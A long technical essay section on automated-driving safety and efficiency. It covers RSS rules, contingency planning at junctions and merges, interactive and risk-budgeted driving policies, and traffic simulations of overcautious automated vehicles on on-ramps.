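A complete driving system is harder to verify, partly because it contains trained neural networks and partly because each traffic situation needs its own rule and proof. Hasuo recommends using RSS as a supervisor. The ordinary driving policy controls the car until it is about to break an RSS condition, and then a simpler controller takes over and makes the proper response. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), control returns to the ordinary policy only once the car meets the condition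 with a margin. Under this arrangement, designers can make the ordinary policy as assertive as they like within the RSS limits, but the supervisor protects the car only in situations that have a written rule.

The engineering association IEEE has turned part of this approach into a standard, IEEE 2846-2022. For a set of traffic situations, the standard lists the assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must take into account. IEEE's working group states that the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The group has since completed an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025. IEEE (2024) also issued a guide, IEEE 3321, that gives developers methods for finding and checking values for the assumptions.

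Mobileye still uses the model, which it listed among its main technologies in December 2025. According to Mobility Engineering's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*, Volkswagen's automated ID. Buzz van runs on Mobileye's RSS-based driving policy. Uber planned to use the van in Los Angeles from 2026. In June 2026 Mobileye announced plans for its own robotaxi fleet, starting with about 100 vehicles in a large US city in 2027.

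Official bodies have so far approved the company's work in more general ways. Mobileye (2026) reported that in March 2026 the German certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision under set conditions. According to S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system*, the audit confirmed that the company complies with the EU regulation on such vehicles. In September, Mobileye (2026) said, citing data from Germany's motor transport authority, that its system accounts for more than 60% of the country's valid testing permits for this kind of vehicle.

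Companies still appear to choose the response time and braking rates themselves, and so how hard their cars may force the driver behind to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked in 2017 for a regulator to set these values, which neither a safety-management audit nor a testing permit does.

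## Merging and intersection policies that are assertive but keep a way out

A car can obey RSS and still be overcautious, so the time it saves depends on its driving policy. Some researchers attribute much of the apparent conflict between safety and saving time to planners that commit too early. If a planner must decide immediately whether another driver will give way, it can only stop in case the driver doesn't, or take a risk by assuming the driver will.

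Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *A non-conservatively defensive strategy for urban autonomous driving*, proposed a way to put off that decision. Li, Zhan and colleagues, in *Adaptive sampling-based motion planning with a non-conservatively defensive strategy for autonomous driving*, explain the reasoning. A planner works out the car's motion for several seconds ahead, but the car carries out only the first part before the planner runs again. At a roundabout, the car may end up going first or giving way. Whichever it turns out to be, the car can make only one movement now. The planner therefore looks for a single speed profile for the next moment that the car can continue in either way, and it compares candidates by their total cost:

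total cost = cost of the shared part + P(pass) × cost of passing + P(yield) × cost of yielding

The car's planner penalizes factors including discomfort, lost time and closeness to other vehicles. When passing is likely, the car starts out much as a confident driver would, but it has a plan ready for yielding.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the shared part the trunk and the continuations branches in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review co-written by one of the 2016 authors. In their general version, every branch must be free of collisions, however unlikely it is, and the probabilities only affect which of the safe plans the car prefers. Li and colleagues tested a looser version that includes closeness to other vehicles among its weighted penalties, so an unlikely near miss counts less than a likely one, although a later filter can reject a candidate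 that breaks set limits. The strict version saves time without accepting a crash on an unlikely branch, while the looser one can accept some risk to save time.

### An example at a junction

Suppose an automated car is approaching a main road at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) to go straight across, and is 40 metres from the give-way line. Another car is coming from the left at 14 m/s (50 km/h), 60 metres from the junction, with its right indicator on. Its driver will probably turn into the side road and leave the way clear. But if the driver has forgotten to cancel the indicator and goes straight on, both cars will reach the crossing point in a little over four seconds.

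A driver who means to turn must first slow to about 5 m/s. At 3 m/s² this takes 28.5 metres, so the driver will start braking 2.25 seconds from now. The automated car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of a quarter of a second. It therefore needs 2.5 + 12.5 = 15 metres to stop, and can wait at most 2.5 seconds before deciding whether to do so. By then a turning driver will have been braking for only a quarter of a second, which is hardly long enough to be sure that the driver is turning.

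The planner can gain time to watch by slowing to 8 m/s over the first two seconds. The car then needs 2 + 8 = 10 metres to stop and reaches its last decision point after 3.5 seconds. By then, a turning driver has slowed to about 10 m/s, while one going straight is still travelling at 14 m/s.

| Plan | If the other car turns off | If it goes straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the indicator and hold 10 m/s | No time lost | Both cars reach the crossing point together |
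| Brake gently from the start and stop | 6.5 s lost | Car stops at the line |
| Ease off to 8 m/s, then decide | 0.6 s lost | Car brakes firmly and stops at the line |

The times assume that the car speeds up again at 2 m/s². The third plan saves nearly six seconds over the second and avoids a crash whichever way the driver goes. Part of the saving comes from looking again, because a car that began braking gently for a full stop but stopped braking after 3.5 seconds would lose only about 1.2 seconds.

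The third plan does use up one kind of margin, because it relies on firm braking. If the road is slippery and the car manages only 3 m/s², it crosses the line at 4 m/s and stops 2.7 metres beyond it, whereas the gentle stop would still have worked.

### Where the way out ends

The point of no return is what engineers call the last place where the car can still stop. Müller and Buchholz (2019), in *A Risk and Comfort Optimizing Motion Planning Scheme for Merging Scenarios*, place it at a distance of v²/(2·b_max) before the yield line, where v is the car's speed and b_max is the hardest braking they accept. (The example above adds the distance covered during the delay.) Past this point, the car has no fail-safe manoeuvre until it is in its new lane, at a matching speed and a safe distance from its neighbours. Their planner lets the car pass the point only if the estimated risk of getting too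 close to the vehicle ahead or behind is below a set limit, and it then locks the plan.

In the example, the stretch lasts about two and a half seconds if the junction is ten metres wide. During that time the car still depends on a prediction, though no longer on a guess made 40 metres away.

That prediction can fail in a way the plan doesn't cover. A driver who wants the petrol station just past the junction will also indicate and slow down, and after 3.5 seconds looks exactly like a driver who is turning off. Zheng and colleagues point out that branching plans guarantee safety only for the outcomes in the tree. Adding more outcomes quickly increases the computation needed. Five nearby cars with two choices each already produce 32 combinations, so in dense traffic the software has to discard some, and it may discard the one that actually happens.

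The planner also needs a rule for when to treat another driver's choice as settled. Zheng and colleagues give a probability above 95% as an illustration and warn that everything after that depends on how reliable the probabilities are. Even if they are perfectly reliable, a car that commits at exactly 95% is wrong one time in twenty. This need not cause a crash, since the other driver may brake, but the car can no longer stop to avoid one.

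Within these limits, planning for the car's later decisions removes one cause of the freezing robot problem. Da (2022) argues in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* that a car need not avoid every place others could reach, because it can react to later observations, which will rule out most of those places. In simulated unprotected left turns and lane merges, Da's planner negotiated well with other traffic and was safer.

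Li and colleagues tried the 2016 strategy on a real Lincoln MKZ in a roundabout scenario with virtual traffic. In one case, a person in a driving simulator controlled a car that could leave the roundabout or stay in it and cross the Lincoln's path. The planner kept both a passing and a yielding profile ready, so the Lincoln did not overreact to a danger that might never arise. In the other case, recorded cars did not make room and the Lincoln slowed down. These runs show that the method works on a real vehicle, but they do not include a crash rate or a measured delay.

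### Planning around the other driver's reaction

In the example, the automated car waits to see what the other driver will do. It could also try to influence the driver, as people do when they nudge towards a lane until somebody slows down. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that uses such reactions. They argued that cars that predict where people will go and then keep out of their way are defensive and hard for other drivers to read.

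The planner solves one problem inside another. Let x be the current positions and speeds, u_R the automated car's next actions, and u_H the human driver's. R_R scores how good the outcome is for the car, and R_H how good it is for the driver.

1. Inner problem: for a given u_R, find the reply u_H* that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H).
2. Outer problem: find the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*), where u_H* changes with u_R.

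The planner predicts how the driver would respond to each manoeuvre it considers, then scores the manoeuvre and the response together. The researchers obtained R_H through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from how they act.

If the planner treats the human-driven car as a moving obstacle with a fixed path, the automated car merges behind it. Sadigh and colleagues found that with the nested version, which accounts for how the driver will respond, the automated car merged in front because it predicted that the driver would brake. It also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third, and at an intersection it backed up slightly, which got the human to go first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them.

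Sadigh and colleagues then tested the planner on people, and the results suggest that it can change their behaviour as intended. A later journal article on the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reports that the car was more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles, an approach it describes as "physically safe". The new planner is more efficient partly because it prompts other people to act.

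### When the other driver does not brake

Suppose the automated car joins a main road at 10 m/s, 16 metres in front of a car doing 20 m/s, and accelerates at 2 m/s². If the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 1.7 metres and then opens again. If that driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, the car behind hits the automated car after two seconds, going 6 m/s (22 km/h) faster. With the first set of RSS values in the previous section, this merge would require a gap of about 75 metres.

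In this merge, the automated car has no way out because only the other driver can prevent the crash, whereas at the junction it could stop by itself until the last moment. A merging car can sometimes keep a way out. If the one in this example had an empty road ahead and could accelerate at 4 m/s² instead of 2, the distracted driver would come no closer than 3.5 metres. The car could also edge towards the lane while it still has room to stop on the ramp, and enter only once the driver has slowed down.

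The nested planner's mathematics helps explain why it may overlook the distracted driver. When Sadigh and colleagues learn what drivers value, they assume that people choose well but not perfectly, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(R_H). If the reward for braking is 3 points higher than for carrying on, the formula gives a 95% chance that the driver brakes and a 5% chance that they don't. But when the car plans, the inner problem returns only the driver's best response, so the car plans as if the driver will certainly brake. Zheng and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of planners in which the car leads and others follow, because a plan built on one response doesn't allow for any other.

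Real drivers may depart from the model for other reasons too. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, argue that people do not constantly search for the best action. In their model, a driver keeps to a plan until the perceived risk passes a personal threshold, then looks for a new plan close to the old one. A driver with a high threshold carries on and benefits when the other driver backs down. An automated car that expected this driver to brake early would keep predicting wrongly until very late in the encounter. Siebinga and colleagues demonstrated their model on a simplified merge between two simulated cars and left a detailed comparison with human behaviour for later work.

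*Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (2020) has the car plan as though the other driver will be uncooperative for a set period and drive normally after that. The longer the period, the more evasive the manoeuvres the car plans, including on a straight road with one oncoming car. The car replans as it drives, so it doesn't have to carry these manoeuvres out. A long period could still make it overcautious, so engineers have to choose how long the car should plan for uncooperative behaviour.

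Another remedy is to try to influence other drivers while planning for more than one response. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that calculate several possible outcomes of a negotiation, such as the other driver yielding or maintaining speed, and look for a first stretch, common to all the plans, that is safe in every outcome. The car can then encourage the other driver to make room without relying on them to do so.

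### Recent tests

The same problem is harder when something blocks the car's view, because the car cannot detect whether anyone is there to negotiate with. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) simulated a junction where a parked truck hides pedestrians. The pedestrians walk out at random times, at a steady 1 m/s, and never react to the car.

The researchers first ran many simulations to estimate the chance of ten crash-free seconds from each position and speed. They assumed the car brakes as soon as it sees someone, so the estimate includes the car's ability to react later. On the road, the controller slows the car if that chance falls below a chosen level of 90% or 95%. The car typically slows on the approach, then speeds up after a critical point to clear the junction. The table gives the share of 50 runs without a crash and the travel time, for three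 starting distances and speeds.

| Controller | 180 m, 2 m/s | 120 m, 6 m/s | 60 m, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes at any hidden risk | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Always stops first | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| Plans for the worst hidden pedestrian | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| Learned from expert driving | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |
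| Holds a set speed | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

From 120 metres, the new method was as safe as the safest alternative and took 25% less time. From 60 metres, it had no crashes and took half as long as the controller that brakes at any hidden risk. The result from 180 metres is less clear. The new method was the fastest but crashed once. Two others never crashed, and one of them held a set speed and arrived less than six seconds later.

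A difference of one crash in 50 runs could easily be chance, and even 50 runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of about 6%. The comparison may also favor the new method, because Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute some of the worst-case planner's crashes to an inaccurate model of the test car, which better tuning might fix. Above all, the method accepts a 5% or 10% risk each time the car crosses, while the exchange rate between time and deaths in the insurers' section allowed one death in hundreds of millions of turns. These tests support the idea that a car can save time by planning for its own later reactions, but they provide little evidence about whether the remaining risk would be acceptable on a street.

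*Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests lane changes and speed choices on simulated roads with two, three and four lanes. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns a driving policy by trial and error. The policy predicts what each nearby driver will do and measures how uncertain the prediction is, giving the most weight to the closest cars. During training, it rates each option by the worst outcome that is plausible given this uncertainty, so it learns to be more careful when other drivers are hard to predict.

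The policy and a rule-based controller both finished every run in the main comparison without a crash. Both took the same time on two lanes, but the new policy was 9% faster on three lanes and 16% faster on four. Two earlier learned policies that treated predictions as certain crashed or failed to finish in 6% and 9% of runs on the two-lane road, and took much longer. When Cheng and colleagues removed the allowance for uncertainty from their policy, it kept the speed gained from prediction but arrived safely less often.

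The trade-off returned when most of the simulated drivers were aggressive. In that traffic, the new policy took 20.9 time steps, compared with 19.5 for the rule-based controller and 18.2 for one of the learned policies. With mostly cautious drivers, it had been the fastest of the three. Keeping a way out seems to add little time when other drivers are predictable and more when they are not.

*Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that loses points in training whenever the car intrudes on road space that others have the right to use. In simulation, the policy increased the smallest headway by 41.8% and the average speed by 2.5%. The car therefore did not gain speed by following more closely, although a larger headway does not necessarily mean a lower crash rate.

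### What simulated drivers leave out

Each of these results depends on how the simulation models people. In the blocked-view test, the pedestrians neither stop nor hurry when they see a car. This could make the junction look more dangerous than it is, since many real pedestrians would step back, or less dangerous, since no simulated pedestrian suddenly runs. Cheng and colleagues made their drivers aggressive by changing two numbers, one for how erratically they drive and one for the smallest gap they leave. Real aggressive drivers presumably also do things that neither number covers, such as speeding up to close a gap.

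The most important missing information is how often real drivers fail to respond, and what happens next. In a simulation, the programmer decides how reliably drivers notice a merging car. If none of the simulated drivers look at their phones, a policy that relies on others to brake will score as well as one that can stop by itself, and will be faster. In IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human*, Arkady Zgonnikov, who helped develop the merging model above, says that existing models of emergencies usually cover only part of how people react, such as reaction time or steering. The team's new model combines perception, decision and action, and Waymo already uses it to compare its cars with human drivers.

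Physical tests avoid some of these problems but have been small. I-Connect007's *Better Autonomous “Reasoning” at Tricky Intersections* describes more than 100 trials in which remote-controlled model cars turned left at an obstructed junction in a mock city. People drove some of the cars with help from the software. Because nobody could get hurt at that scale, these drivers may have braked later than they would on a real road.

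Simulated road users with fixed rules also cannot learn. A real driver who has met many automated cars may learn that they always keep a way out and will use it when challenged. That driver then has less reason to brake for the next automated car, so it will have to use its way out more often than the simulation predicted.

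## A driving policy with an adjustable risk budget

A car that keeps an escape route can postpone the choice between time and safety, but some manoeuvres depend on another driver until the end. Leurent (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving*, concludes that the two goals conflict and that engineers should control the trade-off openly. The thesis, written at the University of Lille with the carmaker Renault, describes a driving policy with a setting for how much danger the car may accept.

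### The garage argument

A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle wants to overtake but can't be certain that the other driver has seen them and won't change lanes at the last moment. The driver can rule out that crash only by not overtaking, and avoiding all such risks would mean not driving at all. Leurent therefore calls the dilemma irreducible, and observes that human drivers resolve it differently, some by forcing their way through traffic and others by driving defensively.

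The argument works against anyone who demands zero risk. It also shows why a car has to consider how likely a crash is, not only whether one is possible. In dense traffic, nearly every option could end in a collision, so a planner that ranks options only by their worst outcome cannot distinguish the one least likely to go wrong. Leurent acknowledges this weakness in the worst-case planners that the thesis also develops.

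But the fact that some risk is unavoidable doesn't show that a car should accept more of it to save time. Suppose the slow vehicle is doing 70 km/h on a road where the car could do 90. Overtaking saves just under two minutes over the next ten kilometres. Staying behind carries some risk too, since the slow driver may brake hard, but that is no reason to add a larger one. At the exchange rate in the insurers' section, overtaking is worthwhile only if it adds no more than about one death per 22 million such manoeuvres. We can't tell from the garage argument whether the real risk is above or below that figure. The argument is also weaker for overtaking than for merging or crossing, because a car has to merge or cross traffic to get to most places, but refusing to overtake only makes it arrive later.

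### Reward, cost and budget

Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, a paper that Leurent co-wrote, describe how the setting works. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the software observes the state of the road *s*, chooses an action *a*, such as changing lanes, and receives a reward R(s, a). In their driving example, the reward is proportional to the car's speed. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

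G_r = R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. With this reward alone, the car would learn to drive as fast as possible. Carrara and colleagues therefore add a separate cost signal C(s, a) for danger, which they total in the same way to give G_c. The policy must then

maximise E[G_r] while keeping E[G_c] ≤ β

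where E means the average over everything that might happen and β is the budget.

In earlier methods, engineers had to choose β before training and retrain the policy to change it. A budgeted policy instead takes β as an input, alongside the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. One trained policy can drive in styles from cautious to aggressive, and somebody can change the setting during a trip. Researchers had already solved such problems for a finite set of situations with known probabilities. Carrara and colleagues extended the method to continuous positions and speeds and to drivers whose behaviour the software has to learn.

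At each step, the car chooses an action as follows:

1. For every action, combined with every budget it could keep for later, a neural network estimates the expected reward and the expected cost.
2. The software keeps only the options that offer the most reward for their cost.
3. Among these, it finds the two whose expected costs lie just below and just above β.
4. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average cost equal β.
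5. The budget attached to the chosen option becomes the new β.

Suppose β is 0.2, staying in lane has an expected cost of 0.05, and overtaking has an expected cost of 0.45. The car overtakes with probability (0.2 − 0.05) ÷ (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.375, or about three times out of eight in identical traffic.

### A single weighted reward

The more common approach combines speed and danger into one score, R − λC, where λ is the weight given to danger. Leurent illustrates the difference with a choice between a safe action, which has no reward and no cost, and a risky one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. The risky action scores 10 − λ, so the best policy always takes the risk if λ is 9 and never does if λ is 11. With a risk budget of one half, the policy takes the risk half the time. An engineer who chose a weight of 9 would allow the maximum risk without having stated a limit.

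A similar jump occurred in a traffic simulation that Parada, Candela and colleagues (2022) describe in *Safe and Efficient Manoeuvring for Emergency Vehicles in Autonomous Traffic*. They trained a group of 30 vehicles, including one emergency vehicle, with a score that combined speed and a risk index derived from the RSS distances. The table shows the results of raising the weight on risk while keeping the weight on speed at 1.

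| Weight on risk | Emergency vehicle's speed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8 m/s | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 18.9 m/s | 4.0 |
| 1 | 7.2 m/s | 0.8 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 cut speed by a third with no sign of fewer collisions. At a weight of 1, the vehicle drove at almost exactly the simulator's minimum speed of 7 m/s. The collision rates are averages over only ten test runs and vary widely, but the change in speed is clear, and nobody could have predicted it from the weights alone.

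Engineers can still use a weighted score to meet a risk budget. They train policies with several values of λ, measure the risk of each, and choose or mix the ones that come closest to the limit. With a budgeted policy, they can state the limit directly and need to train only once.

### Results on a two-way road

Carrara and colleagues tested their method on a simulated road with one lane in each direction. The car started behind slow vehicles, with others approaching in the opposite lane. Each 15-second run had two to six other vehicles, whose behaviour varied at random. They measured risk as the share of the run that the car spent in the opposite lane, so a budget of 0.2 allowed about three seconds there on average.

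| Budget β | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stayed in its lane behind the slow traffic |
| 0.2 | Sometimes overtook, then promptly returned to its lane |
| 1 | Moved into the opposite lane at once, drove as fast as possible and swerved to avoid oncoming cars |

A single budgeted policy performed almost as well as a set of weighted policies that took ten training runs to produce, and its results varied less between training runs. Learning the whole range required training with many budgets. A separate test used a simulated maze with a safe corridor and a risky one with higher rewards. Software that pursued only reward during training concentrated on the risky corridor and later did badly on low risk budgets.

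The car did not fully stay within the strictest limit. With β set to 0, the measured cost was about 0.1, or roughly a second and a half per run in a lane it should never have entered. Carrara and colleagues suggest this may be due to errors in the neural network's estimates or the use of sampled outcomes instead of true averages. In another test, with a simulated spoken booking system, the policy stayed within all its budgets.

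The cost signal is also a rough measure of danger. A second in the opposite lane counts the same whether the nearest oncoming car is 500 metres away or 50. Carrara and colleagues reported speed and time in that lane, not crashes, so their results don't show how many crashes a budget of 0.2 would cause. The setting also mixes risk-taking with rule-breaking, because briefly overtaking can be legal but risky, while staying in the opposite lane to go faster also breaks traffic law.

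### Risk limits at intersections

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a cost signal closer to actual danger. In their simulated junction without traffic lights, the software predicts each vehicle's path and adds to the cost whenever the car's outline, slightly enlarged, would overlap another's, adding more if the car is going faster. A neural network estimates the future cost of each action. If the estimate exceeds 0.05, the software adjusts the steering and acceleration in up to 50 small steps to bring the estimate below that limit. Unlike β, the limit stays fixed after training.

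The method also includes an attention mechanism, a part of the network that learns which nearby vehicles matter most. Leng and colleagues tested the policy with and without each part, with 500 runs each for left turns, right turns and driving straight across. The table gives the averages. "Frozen" means the car neither crashed nor got through within 25 seconds.

| Policy | Collisions | Frozen | Average speed |
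|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 15.2% | 1.5% | 9.36 m/s |
| Risk limit only | 7.6% | 1.7% | 8.93 m/s |
| Attention only | 4.3% | 0.0% | 8.52 m/s |
| Both parts | 1.6% | 0.5% | 8.37 m/s |

Attention alone prevented more crashes than the risk limit alone, and it also eliminated freezing. Adding the risk limit to attention reduced collisions from 4.3% to 1.6%, but the car drove about 2% slower and froze in one crossing out of 200. The results suggest that engineers should first improve how well the car models traffic, because this can reduce both crashes and freezing. Leurent likewise treats better prediction as a way to postpone the trade-off.

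Two established methods for learning under a limit used the same value of 0.05, and their cars crashed in 12.6% and 25.9% of runs, so the limit does not correspond to a 5% chance of crashing. Even the best policy crashed about once in 60 crossings, and once in 36 when turning left. The junction had no cyclists or pedestrians, but Leng and colleagues plan to add them.

### Who would set the budget

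Leurent describes the budget as a slider for the system designer. In practice, that would usually be the manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in quick trips. Passengers could set the budget instead, much as Tesla lets customers choose a driving style, but they would also be choosing a level of risk for everyone around them. A regulator could set β for all companies, as Mobileye's researchers wanted for the RSS parameters.

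An explicit budget would be easier for a regulator to check, because the car could record β throughout each trip and an inspector could see whether anyone had raised it. An inspector would learn much less from a weight inside a reward function, as Parada's results show. But the regulator would also have to define the cost. Otherwise, a company whose cost signal counted only time in the opposite lane could meet a very strict budget while its cars followed others much too closely.

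The regulator would also have to specify what period the budget covers. If the budget limited the chance of a crash to one in a million for each 15 seconds of driving, it would allow a risk of about one in 4,200 per hour.

Even with a good definition, very different behaviour can produce the same average. A car that spends three seconds of every 15-second run in the opposite lane has an average cost of 0.2. So does a car that stays in its own lane for four runs out of five and spends all of the fifth in the opposite lane. A regulator could instead limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst runs, for example the worst 5%. The first car still scores 0.2 on that measure, but the second scores 1. Leurent proposes such measures, though to replace planning based only on the worst outcome, but in 2020 knew of no algorithm that could guarantee performance on them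 with continuous positions and speeds.

### From simulation to the road

A policy that meets its risk budget in simulation may exceed it on the road because the expected risk depends on how the simulated drivers behave. If real drivers fail to make room twice as often as simulated ones, overtaking becomes more dangerous, but β stays the same. The car would keep accepting manoeuvres it should reject.

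Training repeatedly updates the estimates of reward and cost. Carrara and colleagues proved that these updates do not always bring the estimates closer to a single answer, although the estimates did settle in the experiments. Leurent later proved in a thesis that the updates do bring them closer when expected reward doesn't rise too steeply with expected cost, a condition that real traffic may not meet.

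Training on real roads would expose the policy to real drivers, but it would also cause crashes. Leurent estimates that learning the simple simulated tasks in the thesis took about 50,000 steps, equivalent to 15 hours of driving, and involved around 2,000 collisions. In an earlier intersection experiment without a risk budget, the best policies still crashed in 6% of runs after training.

Leurent also cautions that the thesis's formal safety guarantees are "only worth as much as their underlying assumptions", and gives the example of a tree or a package falling onto the road, which the model leaves out. Possible next steps include refining a policy trained in simulation with recorded driving data, or letting it practise on the road with a human ready to intervene. Neither would quickly show whether a car was keeping to a very strict risk budget, because fatal crashes are too rare for a test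 programme to measure their rate.

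## What happens on an on-ramp when many vehicles are overcautious

A car with a very strict risk budget would join a motorway only when it found a very long gap. One such car delays the few vehicles behind it, but the delay can spread when many cars drive the same way. Yan and colleagues simulated an on-ramp where up to 80% of the vehicles were automated and overcautious. At 80%, most of the vehicles that entered the ramp had not got through when the simulation ended.

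### How the ramp jams

The test used SUMO, a traffic simulator that moves each vehicle separately according to a model of its driver. A ramp joins a two-lane motorway, and traffic on the motorway has priority. The two roads together receive 3,500 vehicles an hour, and each run lasts 20 minutes.

Human drivers kept SUMO's usual settings. For the automated vehicles, Yan and colleagues cut the parameter for accepting gaps from 1 to 0.1. SUMO divides the gap a driver needs by this number, so these vehicles wanted ten times the usual room when changing lanes. They also no longer changed lanes just to go faster. Their maximum acceleration fell from 2.6 to 2 m/s² and their maximum braking from 4.5 to 3.5 m/s². (The paper gives the two pairs the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

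Even when only 5% of vehicles are automated, the automated vehicles on the ramp stop and queue for a gap. The human drivers behind them pull out, pass the queue and get onto the motorway by making drivers there slow down. As the share of automated vehicles rises, the queue grows until it fills the whole merging lane. Human drivers then can't reach the place where they would have pushed in, so they wait too. When 80% of vehicles are automated, only about 30% of the vehicles on the ramp get through during the run.

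A small trial could therefore understate the harm overcautious cars would do in large numbers, because human drivers compensate for the first few. In this simulation, they do so by forcing motorway traffic to slow, so the cars' caution also delays people who are never in the queue.

The volume of traffic does not explain the jam, because 96.5% of all vehicles got through at the same volume of 3,500 an hour when the automated vehicles drove with SUMO's usual settings. But a tenfold gap is extreme, and Yan and colleagues chose it to represent caution, not to match recordings of real cars. The automated vehicles that Lyu and colleagues studied followed more closely than human drivers did at motorway speeds. Yan and colleagues also changed all the settings at once, so their result doesn't show how much of the jam comes from the gaps alone.

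### What a standing start costs the motorway

A car that waits at the end of the ramp also disrupts motorway traffic more when it merges. Tang and Hu (2025) calculate how much in *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*. Suppose motorway traffic moves at speed v, and a car joins at a lower speed m and accelerates at a rate a.

1. The car needs (v − m)/a seconds to reach the speed of the traffic.
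2. During that time its average speed is (v + m)/2, so it falls (v − m)²/(2a) metres behind where a car at full speed would have been.
3. That distance becomes empty road in front of it, which nobody behind can use. At speed v, it amounts to a loss of

(v − m)² / (2·a·v) seconds of lane time for each merge.

When motorway traffic is moving at 105 km/h, a car that accelerates at 2 m/s² loses about 1.6 seconds while getting up to speed if it joins at 56 km/h, and 7.3 seconds if it joins from a standstill.

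Tang and Hu checked the formula against recordings of human drivers at a merge on Interstate 80 in California. The motorway lane next to the ramp could carry at most 1,538 vehicles an hour, but during 15 minutes of congestion it carried only 1,120 an hour. The formula predicted 1,174.

They then simulated a single automated car choosing where to merge along a 150-metre lane. Under one simple rule, the car takes the first acceptable gap, usually at low speed. Under another, it always waits until the end of the lane to merge. Their own planner weighs the delay to other traffic against a crash-risk index based on how hard the following drivers would have to brake.

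| Where the car merges | Total delay (vehicle-seconds) | Crash-risk index |
|---|---|---|
| First acceptable gap | 141 | 6.62 |
| End of the lane | 131 | 5.77 |
| Planner, counting only delay | 120 | 5.37 |
| Planner, counting only risk | 122 | 5.33 |

The planner caused less delay and risk than either rule, and it made little difference whether it was set to reduce delay or risk. Much of both comes from the difference in speed between the merging car and the traffic, so a car that uses the ramp to build up speed can save time without accepting more risk. However, the test measures risk with an index rather than a count of crashes, and it leaves out any queue on the ramp.

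### How much caution it takes

The British government commissioned simulations with a wider range of driving styles. Atkins' *Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles on Traffic Flow Technical Report* (2016) describes nine levels, from very cautious (1) to very assertive (9). Level 4 is slightly more cautious than today's drivers. The table shows the change in maximum flow past a motorway merge relative to traffic with no automated vehicles.

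| Level | 25% automated | 50% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.8% | −17.7% | −29.9% |
| 3 | −2.8% | −5.5% | −10.2% |
| 4 | −0.1% | +1.0% | +3.2% |
| 5 | +5.2% | +11.6% | +23.8% |
| 9 | +13.9% | +28.3% | +67.3% |

Slightly cautious cars do not reduce an on-ramp's capacity, because software holds a steadier speed than people do, which makes up for the longer gaps. Capacity falls seriously only when the cars are much more cautious. When all traffic was automated, even the most cautious cars reduced capacity by only 11% at a roundabout, compared with 39% on a single-lane road.

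The 30% loss at the merge isn't directly comparable with Yan's more severe result, because Atkins counted all vehicles passing the merge, most of which were already on the motorway, whereas Yan's figure covers only those on the ramp. A ramp can fail almost completely while total flow falls much less. Both studies also leave stuck vehicles out of their delay figures. In Atkins' merge model, the average delay appeared to drop just as the motorway filled up, because the cars stuck in the merging lane never passed the measuring point. Yan's travel times include only vehicles that got through, so they understate the delay at the worst moments.

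Atkins' *Research on the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles on Traffic Flow* (2016) also simulated a 20-kilometre motorway network with a mixture of driving styles. Average delay at busy times rose by 0.9% when a quarter of the vehicles had some automation and fell by 34% when all of them did. These results are weak evidence about an overcautious fleet. In the first case, most of the automated vehicles had only driver assistance, and the most cautious style made up just 1.25% of traffic.

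Some caution is more for passengers' comfort than for safety. In 2015, Scott Le Vine and colleagues at Imperial College London simulated a four-way junction with traffic lights where a quarter of the cars were driverless. Atkins reports that the junction lost between 21% and 54% of its capacity when those cars gave passengers a ride as smooth as a high-speed train's. Greater Auckland's *Driverless cars to increase congestion* (2015) reports that Le Vine compared the effect to being stuck behind a heavy lorry when the light turns green.

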